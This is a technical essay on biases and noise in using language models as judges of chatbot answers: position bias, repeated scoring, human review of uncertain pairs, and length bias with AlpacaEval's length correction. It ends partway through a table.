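Judging each pair once, in a randomly chosen order, takes half as many judgments. In the example above, A would win 50% of the questions on average, but its win rate in a single run could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on which orders were chosen.

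Zheng and colleagues suggest random order for large evaluations, because chance affects the result less when there are more questions. Eighty questions are not really enough. In the comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT, there are at least 22 questions on which the random order would decide whether Vicuna wins. This alone gives Vicuna's number of wins a standard deviation of about √22/2, or 2.3 questions (3 percentage points). Random order also makes it impossible to measure the conflict rate, because the evaluator judges each pair only once.

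### What averaging cancels

Averaging removes position bias completely only under certain conditions. Let d be A's lead over B on one question if the order had no effect. Let p be the extra points that A gets from coming first, and q the extra points that B gets from coming first. Then:

- A's lead when A comes first = d + p
- A's lead when B comes first = d − q
- average of the two = d + (p − q)/2

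If p and q are equal, the last term is zero and the average is d. The bonus may vary from question to question, as long as both answers to a question would get the same one. If the bonus depends on which answer receives it, the average differs from d by half the difference between p and q.

The scale's upper limit can easily cause this. Suppose that A's answer deserves 10 and B's 8, and that coming first normally adds a point. A can't score above 10, so the scores are 10–8 with A first and 10–9 with B first. A's average lead is 1.5 points instead of 2, and more swapping won't recover the missing half point.

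Even if coming first adds the same bonus for every chatbot, it can distort relative scores after averaging over both orders, just as a stricter or more lenient judge would. Suppose a chatbot deserves 4 points per question, its opponent deserves 8, and coming first adds one point. The averages over both orders are 4.5 and 8.5, so the weaker chatbot's relative score rises from 50% to 53%.

The loss is larger with verdicts. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every chatbot a 50% win rate across both orders, however good the chatbot was. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models less extreme judges, which prefer A with probability σ(x + β) when A comes first and σ(x − β) when A comes second. Here x is A's lead in quality, β is how strongly the judge favors the first position, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

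If the answers are equally good, x is 0 and the two probabilities average to one half, so neither chatbot gains. If x is 1, a judge without position bias would prefer A 73% of the time. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, which makes β about 2.2, would prefer A 96% of the time when A comes first and 23% when it comes second, an average of 60%. The better chatbot is still ahead, but its margin over 50% falls from 23 points to 10.

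Judging each pair in both orders keeps the order from making an evaluator name the wrong winner, but it doesn't restore the sensitivity to quality that a biased judge loses. Liu and colleagues show that, for answers of nearly equal quality, position bias multiplies this sensitivity by about 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equal answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. When they averaged both orders on real judgements, their sensitivity estimate for one judge, Llama-4-Scout, was 54% of the estimate from a model that accounted for position.

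### When a swap lowers accuracy

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested several remedies for bias on five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One remedy was the strict rule, which records a tie whenever the judge's verdicts in the two orders differ. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, it raised every judge's agreement with human labels, but only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 63.5% to 68.2%, was statistically significant.

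Soumik then tried the same rule on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a set of adversarial comparisons in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Every judge did worse, with GPT-4o falling from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.5% to 76.0%.

This happens because every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie always counts as wrong. A judge might be right in both orders on 65 pairs out of 100, wrong in both on 15, and right in only one order on the other 20. If it judges each pair once, in random order, it gets about 75 right. If it judges each pair in both orders, the 20 inconsistent pairs become ties and it gets 65 right, though its verdicts in each order have not changed. If a tie earned half a mark, the score would be 75 again.

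On MT-Bench, people declared a tie on 97 of the 400 comparisons, while GPT-4o declared only 14 when it judged each pair once. Judging each pair in both orders raised GPT-4o's count to 83, so some of the improvement may come from declaring about as many ties as people did.

Soumik rejects half marks because many users of a judge need a definite answer. Someone choosing which of two replies to send to a customer does need one. An evaluator comparing two chatbots over 80 questions needs it much less, because a tie on a question the judge can't settle does little harm.

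Soumik also calls position bias "negligible" in these five judges, but measured it by showing them two identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had already found that the judges of 2023 always declared a tie between identical answers, even though those judges had severe position bias on answers that were only similar. Soumik's tie counts also suggest position bias, since GPT-4o's rise from 14 ties to 83 means that its two verdicts disagreed on roughly 70 or more of the 400 pairs.

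### Newer judges and reasoning models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are nearly immune to position bias. The paper tested them on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option from A to D, and on questions whose answer lay in one of 20 documents. The finding may not extend to pairwise judging, because both of those tasks have a correct answer that a model can reach by thinking longer, whereas two decent travel blog posts may have no clear winner.

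Pairwise tests are less encouraging. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 21 judges compare MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. It predicted that three reasoning models would stay within 5 percentage points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. DeepSeek V3.2 in its thinking mode was one of the models that looked almost immune on multiple-choice questions. Across all the judges, the gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A low figure doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that favours the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half would score zero.

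The 18 pairwise judges that Liu and colleagues compared in *OSCAR* vary even more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when it was given the same pair in both orders. Kimi K2 Thinking, also a reasoning model, favored the first answer only slightly.

Small, cheap models are still unreliable when they judge each pair in only one order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent judgements on 25.3% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

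The direction of the bias is no easier to predict than with GPT-3.5. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries, 273 of its 329 order-dependent results favoured the second summary and 27 the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned even more towards the second summary, with 794 order-dependent results favouring it and one favouring the first.

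*Tampered ML* (2026) tested pairwise judgment on a task with a right answer. Models saw two versions of a machine learning study's design, one with a planted flaw, and were asked which was better. Models often chose the sound design in one order and the flawed one in the other, and they were more often right when the sound design came first.

The researchers then looked at the explanations from pairs where a model was right in only one order. Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the most visible position biases, identified the planted flaw in 92% of the explanations for its correct verdicts, yet it chose the flawed design when the order changed. An evaluator who asked only once, in the favourable order, would have received a correct verdict with a sound argument and had no reason to doubt it.

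## Scoring the same pair several times and averaging

GPT-4 can give different scores to the same two answers even when their order stays the same. The usual remedy for this judge noise is *repeated scoring*, in which the evaluator sends an identical prompt several times and averages the results. For example, Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023) averaged three GPT-4 ratings per pair in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*. Averaging reduces judge noise, but this noise is often a small part of the total uncertainty, and using the same number of GPT-4 calls on new questions usually reduces that uncertainty more.

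### Why an identical prompt gets different scores

To produce a score, GPT-4 assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word, part of a word or a number), and the software draws one. Suppose 8 has a probability of 50%, 9 has 45% and 7 has 5%. At a temperature of 1, the software draws with these probabilities, so an evaluator who repeats the prompt will see an 8 about half the time.

At a lower temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At the Vicuna script's temperature of 0.2, the 8 rises to 63%, the 9 falls to 37% and the 7 falls to nearly zero. The score can therefore still vary between runs when two scores start with similar probabilities, but it rarely varies when one starts well ahead. If the 8 had started at 70% and the 9 at 25%, the 8 would come up more than 99% of the time.

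A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different replies.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size varies with how many people are using the service, and it can change the order in which the server adds numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies changing batch sizes as the largest source of variation. The differences are tiny, but they can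 change the score when an 8 and a 9 are almost equally likely.

### How much judges vary

Most recent measurements are of judges other than the original GPT-4. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, so 45 votes for A, three for B and two ties give a flip rate of 10%. At temperature 1 the average flip rate was 13.6%, but few pairs were near it. The mean was 2.9% for 14 of the pairs and 23.6% for the other 15. At temperature 0 the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

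These figures probably overstate judge noise. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so some of the flips must come from position bias, and the answers were deliberately close in quality. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) kept the order fixed by using the same prompts in every run, and still found a lot of variation. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of their three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons.

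Repeated judgments vary much more at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier studies that found judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, but the test was easy because the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

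Noise matters more when the models have similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times each. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as a typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

### What repeats reduce

Let d(i, r) be A's score minus B's on question i, the r-th time the judge scores that pair. The evaluator keeps the answers in the same order throughout. The difference has four parts:

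d(i, r) = μ + q(i) + b + e(i, r)

- μ is the true mean difference, A's average lead over all questions of this kind.
- q(i) is the question effect, the amount by which A's true lead on question i is above or below μ.
- b is the order effect, the points that A gains or loses because of its position.
- e(i, r) is the judge noise, which averages zero and changes with every repeat.

When the evaluator averages R scores for one question, μ, q(i) and b stay as they are, because they are the same in every repeat. Only the noise shrinks. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and if the noise has a variance of σₑ² and the repeats are independent, the average of R repeats has a noise variance of σₑ²/R. The question effects have their own variance, σ_q², so the averages for different questions scatter with a variance of σ_q² + σₑ²/R. Taking the mean over n independent questions divides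 this by n:

variance of the mean = (σ_q² + σₑ²/R) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller derives the same formula for a model that answers each question several times. Adding questions reduces both terms, while adding repeats reduces only the second.

The order effect b does not appear in the formula because it adds the same amount every time. It shifts the expected result from μ to μ + b. Adding questions or repeats in one order makes the estimate of μ + b more precise, but only judging in both orders can cancel b.

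### An illustrative example

Suppose the question effects have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the judge noise has one of 0.8, which together give single scores a standard deviation of 2.0 points. These numbers are illustrative, but real scores suggest they are reasonable. GPT-4's ten score differences between LLaMA and Alpaca on the generic Vicuna questions have a standard deviation of about 2.3. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated scores for a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would imply about 0.85 for the difference between two separately scored answers.

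With 20 questions scored once, the standard error is √((3.24 + 0.64)/20), or 0.44. Scoring each question three times cuts the 0.64 to 0.21 and the standard error to 0.42. The last column below shows the 95% interval if A leads by 0.6 points.

| Questions | Scores per question | Calls to the judge | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.44 | −0.26 to 1.46 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.42 | −0.21 to 1.41 |
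| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.41 | −0.20 to 1.40 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.10 to 1.10 |

With 60 calls, an evaluator can score 20 questions three times each, for a standard error of 0.42, or 60 questions once each, for a standard error of 0.25. Only the 60-question test gives an interval that excludes zero. Scoring each question once would take 22 or 23 questions to reach 0.42, so the 40 extra calls on the original 20 questions reduce the standard error only as much as two or three new questions would. No number of repeats on those 20 questions could bring it below 0.40.

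In real data, the question effect also includes everything else that stays the same when the judge scores a pair again. For example, GPT-4 may overlook Alpaca's mistakes about Python every time. The effect also includes random variation in the chatbots' answers, because each chatbot normally answers a question only once. If GPT-4 scores LLaMA's blank email ten times, it judges the same blank email each time.

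Sida Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that chance in their answers typically caused more variation than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference between typical models from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. This reduction comes from having the models answer again, so rescoring the same answers would not produce it. An evaluator who can afford three judge calls per question should consider collecting three new pairs of answers and scoring each once, which averages out both the chatbots' luck and the judge's noise.

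### Why 60 scores are not 60 observations

In the example, the correct standard error for three repeats of 20 questions is 0.42. Putting all 60 scores into the formula would give about 0.25, the same as for 60 different questions, and A's lead of 0.6 points would look statistically significant when it isn't.

A judge with no noise would give each of the 20 pairs the same scores in all three rounds, so the second and third rounds would add no information. Calculating the standard error from the pooled scores would still mistakenly shrink it by a factor of about √3.

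Miller warns against pooling because several scores for one question are not independent draws from the possible questions. The solution is to average the repeats for each question first, then calculate the standard error from the 20 averages. That standard error already includes any remaining judge noise, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate it separately. Anyone who reports "60 evaluations" should also report how many different questions they cover.

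### When repeats are worth paying for

If the total number of judge calls is fixed at C = n × R, the formula becomes (Rσ_q² + σₑ²)/C. This is smallest when R is 1, however noisy the judge is. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for repeated answers: it is best to use as many different questions as possible, and to collect more answers per question only when the questions run out.

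The supply of questions is limited, though, and new ones cost money because someone has to write them and both chatbots have to answer them. With the standard deviations from the example, scoring each question a second time is better value than adding questions once a new question costs more than about ten judge calls. Wang and colleagues paid $2.00 to have GPT-4 judge 80 pairs once, so ten calls cost about 25 cents, and few people will write a good question for that. Repeats can therefore be worth paying for in a small hand-written test, but they don't make up for its size.

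Repeated scoring helps more when the judge is very noisy. If the standard deviations in the example were swapped, to 0.8 for the questions and 1.8 for the judge, scoring 20 questions three times would cut the standard error from 0.44 to 0.29. An evaluator can check how noisy the judge is with a small pilot, by scoring 20 pairs three times each and calculating the variance of the three score differences for each pair. If the differences for a pair are 1, 2 and 0 points, for example, their variance is 1. The average of these variances over the 20 pairs is an estimate of the judge noise variance.

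Published variance figures are a poor substitute for such a pilot. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues measured variances between questions of 0.39 to 1.53 for five models, and leftover variances of 0.56 to 1.49. The leftover variance includes both judge noise and each judge's consistent reactions to particular questions and answers, which would recur in every repeat. The similar ranges therefore don't show that judge noise is as large as question variance.

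Repeats are also the only way to find out which verdicts are unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts on 86.6% of questions on average. A majority of three matched it about 90% of the time, and 11 votes were enough for 95%. On the half of the questions with the more consistent verdicts, three votes were enough for 95%, while the other half needed 15 to reach 90%. It would make sense to score every pair three times and then use the remaining calls on pairs where the first three verdicts differ. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be wrong.

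### Stability and accuracy

If GPT-4 gives nearly the same scores three times in a row at temperature 0.2, the scores are repeatable. This is only weak evidence that they are correct, because GPT-4 could make the same mistake each time.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to 1,151 physics questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, with five runs at each of the two higher settings. Its average error was about 0.11 of the available marks when the prompt included a correct solution, and between 0.36 and 0.37 at every temperature when the solution was false. Checking only whether the average changed between temperatures would not have revealed this more than threefold increase in error.

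*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports agreement between repeated calls of 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect agreement. It attributes this very high agreement to stable scoring patterns, "correct or not". In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored every response three times. The paper sensibly reports the share of responses with three identical scores separately from the judges' agreement with people.

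Lowering the temperature can make a judge look more certain without making it more accurate. For example, a judge that would prefer A's answer 55% of the time at temperature 1 might prefer it nearly every time at temperature 0, making a close call look like a clear win. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce variance, because this may only shift the variance to differences between questions, which repeated scoring can't remove. In one of Miller's examples with true-or-false questions, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller is writing about the model that answers the questions, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge's verdicts.

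Experiments with judges mostly support this advice. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested a judge that scored four responses and picked a winner. With one call, its accuracy was 72.5% at temperature 0 and 71.7% at temperature 1. Averaging eight calls raised these figures to 77.1% and 81.5%. A smaller judge with eight calls reached 79.2%, better than the larger judge with one call.

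Haldar and Hockenmaier found smaller gains when judges checked whether summaries were faithful to their sources. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. This drop is no larger than the ordinary variation between their runs, though they describe it as a loss of performance. It seems safer to conclude that temperature hardly matters for a single call, and that an evaluator who plans to average should keep some randomness.

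### Testing the remedies against human labels

Wang and colleagues tested repeated scoring by GPT-4 on answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to the 80 Vicuna questions. Three of the researchers independently labelled each pair of answers as a win, tie or loss, and the majority label counted as correct.

They also changed the Vicuna prompt so that GPT-4 writes its explanation before the scores instead of after. Each sample contains a new explanation, so the average draws on several lines of reasoning.

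The table shows how often each method matched the human majority. With three possible results, random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | ChatGPT as judge | Cost with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, scores first | 52.7% | 44.4% | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, one sample | 56.5% | 52.6% | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, three samples | 58.7% | 53.2% | $3.19 |
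| Explanation first, six samples | 60.9% | 55.6% | $6.38 |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% | $6.38 |
| The same, with people judging a fifth of the pairs | 73.8% | 71.3% | $23.10 |
| Average human labeller | 71.7% | 71.7% | $30.00 |

Asking for the explanation first is the best value, because it cost nothing extra in this test and gained about three questions out of 80 with GPT-4 and between six and seven with ChatGPT. Going from one sample to three gained about two more questions with GPT-4 and less than one with ChatGPT. Some of this second gain may come from the temperature change rather than averaging, because Wang and colleagues took single samples at temperature 0 and multiple samples at temperature 1.

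GPT-4's accuracy was 60.9% with six samples in one order and 62.5% with three in each order, which cost the same. The difference is about one question in 80, far too small to show which method is better. ChatGPT was also more accurate with the samples split, by two or three questions, but that result comes from the same 80 pairs and labels. The better argument for splitting the samples is that repeats in a single order do not reduce the order effect. All the automatic remedies together raised GPT-4's accuracy by about eight questions.

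With ChatGPT as the judge, Wang and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven samples and got the best results from three. They also got better results at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 than at 0.2, which makes the samples too similar, or at 1.4, which makes the judge's writing worse.

The figure for the average human is somewhat inflated because each labeller's own vote, unlike GPT-4's, counted toward the majority used as the correct result.

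### Sending the uncertain pairs to people

The 73.8% in the table comes from a rule that uses disagreement between repeats to decide which pairs people should judge. After three samples in each order, Wang and colleagues have six results for every pair, each a win, tie or loss for the same chatbot. They measure how mixed the results are by their *entropy*:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is each outcome's share of the six results, where an outcome is a win, tie or loss, and the sum runs over the outcomes that occur. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 for six wins, 0.45 for five wins and a tie, 0.69 for three wins and three losses, and 1.10, the maximum, for two of each. The evaluator ranks the pairs by entropy and sends the highest fifth, 16 of the 80, to three people, whose majority opinion replaces GPT-4's result.

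GPT-4's accuracy then rises from 50 of 80 questions to 59, which is higher than the average human's. The comparison is unfair because the 16 pairs are scored against the same majority labels they were given, so they are always counted as correct. GPT-4 itself must have been right on the other 43.

The entropy rule was a useful improvement on choosing pairs at random. GPT-4 was originally right on 50 of the 80 pairs, so it must have been right on only 7 of the 16 that went to people, compared with 43 of the 64 that didn't. The rule therefore corrected nine mistakes, while sending 16 random pairs would have corrected about six and raised accuracy to 70%. Wang and colleagues also found that the rule beat random selection when ChatGPT was the judge.

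GPT-4 still disagreed with the human majority on 21 of the 64 pairs it kept, about a third. Sending more pairs to people would catch some of these mistakes, but a pair that GPT-4 gets wrong the same way all six times has an entropy of zero, so it would be among the last sent to them.

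## Checking whether longer answers win because they are longer

Order swaps and repeated scoring can't remove a bias towards longer answers. If GPT-4 gives the longer answer an extra point, it does so in both orders and in every repeat, so averaging doesn't remove it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* with judges that favour elaborate answers. The judges had to find the five best answers in a pool of 30. They found about 61% of them, and taking a majority vote over both orders didn't change that figure.

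### Useful length and padding

Zheng and colleagues define *verbosity bias* as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear, less accurate or otherwise worse than shorter ones. Longer answers are often better, so preferring them is not always bias. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, a judge should reward an answer for adding a useful warning about silk, but ignore or penalise an opening paragraph on how common wine stains are. Since the Vicuna template asks for detail, a judge that prefers the fuller answer may be following instructions.

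A correlation between length and winning doesn't show why longer answers win. If the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons, the judge may be biased toward length itself, the longer answers may contain more of what users need, or the better chatbots may happen to write more.

On MT-Bench, the better chatbots usually write longer answers. *INSPECTORRAGET* (Fadnis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 usually wrote the longer answer and won, while LLaMA and Alpaca rarely wrote the longer answer and usually lost. Length and win rate were strongly correlated whether GPT-4 or people judged. So GPT-4's preference for long answers on MT-Bench is not by itself evidence of bias. Agreement with people doesn't rule out bias, though, since length can impress them too.

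People and the judge sometimes disagree. In one example from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), the request was to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

*Reliability without Validity* reports correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench, and concludes that verbosity bias is now small. This is hard to reconcile with the strong link that Fadnis and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The 21 judges agreed with the human label on 79% to 85% of comparisons without a tie, so if human votes correlate with length, the judges' verdicts should too, to some extent. Even a correlation of zero would not prove that a judge is fair, because if the longer answers are better on average, a fair judge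 should prefer them more often than not.

### Padding answers on purpose

A better test changes an answer's length but not its content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information. They then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

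GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). GPT-4 clearly did better here, but its failure rate is uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from about 1% to 28%.

The test is also easy, because a list that repeats itself is obvious and even a tie counts as a pass, though the padded answer is plainly worse to read. The test doesn't cover the padding that chatbots actually produce, such as introductions, caveats, and sentences that sound informative but add nothing. It also compares an answer only with a padded copy of itself, so it can't show how many points GPT-4 would give for length when two chatbots have written different answers.

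Hu and colleagues tried more kinds of padding, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as both chatbot and judge. An answer pasted three times in a row won fewer than half of its comparisons with a single copy. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. But answers GPT-4 wrote when asked to cover all relevant aspects beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones.

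They conclude that length helps mainly by adding information. That is a reasonable reading of how this judge behaves, but it leaves open whether users want the extra information. Without any further training, a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers on the Vicuna questions from 50% to 73%, and GPT-3.5's from 9% to 36%.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o-mini, which penalised obvious filler but always chose the more elaborate of two answers with the same content. The repetitive-list test doesn't include padding that looks like substance, which seems to be the main risk.

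### Removing the request for detail

An evaluator can also change the prompt instead of the answers. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning*, had GPT-4 answer the Vicuna questions both in ordinary text and by writing a Python program that prints the answer. The program answers were longer on only 19 of the 80 questions. GPT-4 then judged the answers, first with the Vicuna prompt and then with a version that didn't include detail as a criterion.

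| Measure | Vicuna prompt | Without the request for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Relative score of the program answers | 93.1% | 105.1% |
| Length measure | 72.7% | 26.7% |

The winner changed although the answers stayed the same. An evaluator using the first prompt would conclude that writing programs makes GPT-4's answers worse, while one using the second would conclude that it makes them better.

The length measure takes the share of comparisons that the longer answer wins, finds its distance from 50%, and doubles it. A value of 72.7% therefore means that the longer answer won about 86% of the time. The formula ignores direction, so the 26.7% could mean that the longer answer won 63% of the time or 37%. The program answers were mostly shorter and now scored higher, so 37% is quite possible.

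The change cannot all be credited to the missing request for detail, because the second prompt also dropped "helpfulness" from the criteria and told GPT-4 not to favour longer or shorter answers. And when Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 writing both kinds of answer, the relative score barely changed (101.2% to 102.5%) and the length measure rose from 3.1% to 10.3%. Deleting only the detail criterion and judging the same answers again would isolate its effect.

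### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Another approach is to let the judge prefer longer answers and correct the results afterwards. The best-known correction is used in AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answer with that of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

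AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Then chatbot makers began competing for places on the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily they could exploit the judge's preference for length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

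Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts by fitting a formula to the judge's preferences:

P(chatbot wins) = σ(m + φ × tanh(L) + g)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

- m is the chatbot's overall advantage over the baseline.
- L is the chatbot's answer length minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less: tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(2) is 0.96.
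- φ is the strength of the link between length and winning for this chatbot.
- g allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

After fitting the formula to the judge's preferences, Dubois and colleagues set L to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose m is −0.4, φ is 0.8, g is zero, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer is then σ(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76) = σ(0.21), or 55%. With L set to zero, it falls to σ(−0.4), or 40%.

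On the real leaderboard, models with short answers gained the most. The lengths below are averages relative to the baseline's.

| Model | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

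The ranking also agreed more closely with human votes. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is encouraging but not conclusive, because it narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.07) and Arena's voters may themselves favor long answers.

The correction can be exploited too. Someone could cut a chatbot's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula would then attribute the defeats to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ small, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

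### Whether the correction removes deserved credit

The main objection is that the formula can't separate wins due to length from wins due to better content in longer answers. If a chatbot writes more on the questions where it has more to contribute, those answers will be both longer and better, and φ will reflect some of the difference in quality. Setting L to zero then removes that part of the difference from the comparison. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

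One of their main results relies on the same assumption. After the correction, asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raises its win rate only from 50% to 51.6%, and asking it to be concise lowers it only to 41.9%. They count this as a success because the score has become harder to manipulate. But if some of the detailed answers were more useful, the score should have risen more.

Xu and colleagues tested length corrections against independent measures of quality and found both gains and losses. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge LLMBar, the adversarial set on which order swaps lowered accuracy. In one part of it, people preferred the longer answer in 13% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini did in 40%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On the non-adversarial pairs, people and the judge chose the longer answer about equally often, and the correction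 changed almost nothing.

On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, the longer summaries tended to be better. The method found 52% of the best summaries there without a length correction and 43% with one. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality grew, and it made results worse once the correlation passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

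### Newer judges

Soumik measured how strongly five judges preferred longer answers between April and June 2025. The test used 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words) that was meant to add no facts. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

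| Judge | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for step-by-step analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

With the plain prompt, the Llama and Gemini judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. Soumik treats these as differences between model families, but GPT-4o's score rose by 0.30 when only the prompt changed, so it is neutral with one prompt at most. Claude's score of −0.12 is also weak evidence, because with 50 pairs a 95% interval can extend up to 0.28 on either side of the score, easily far enough to include zero.

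As a control, Soumik paired 25 long answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. The longer answers were more complete, and with the plain prompt every judge chose them in at least 88% of pairs. Claude and GPT-4o therefore respond to length, content or both, even though they were neutral on the expanded answers.

Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges on answers whose quality they controlled. They built each answer to a factual question from a fixed number of true and false statements, so that more true statements meant higher quality. Half the answers were terse, and the rest were padded with clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. Each pool of 30 contained exactly five answers with no false statements, and the task was to identify those five from the judges' comparisons.

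| Judge | Taste for elaboration | Best answers found | Found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
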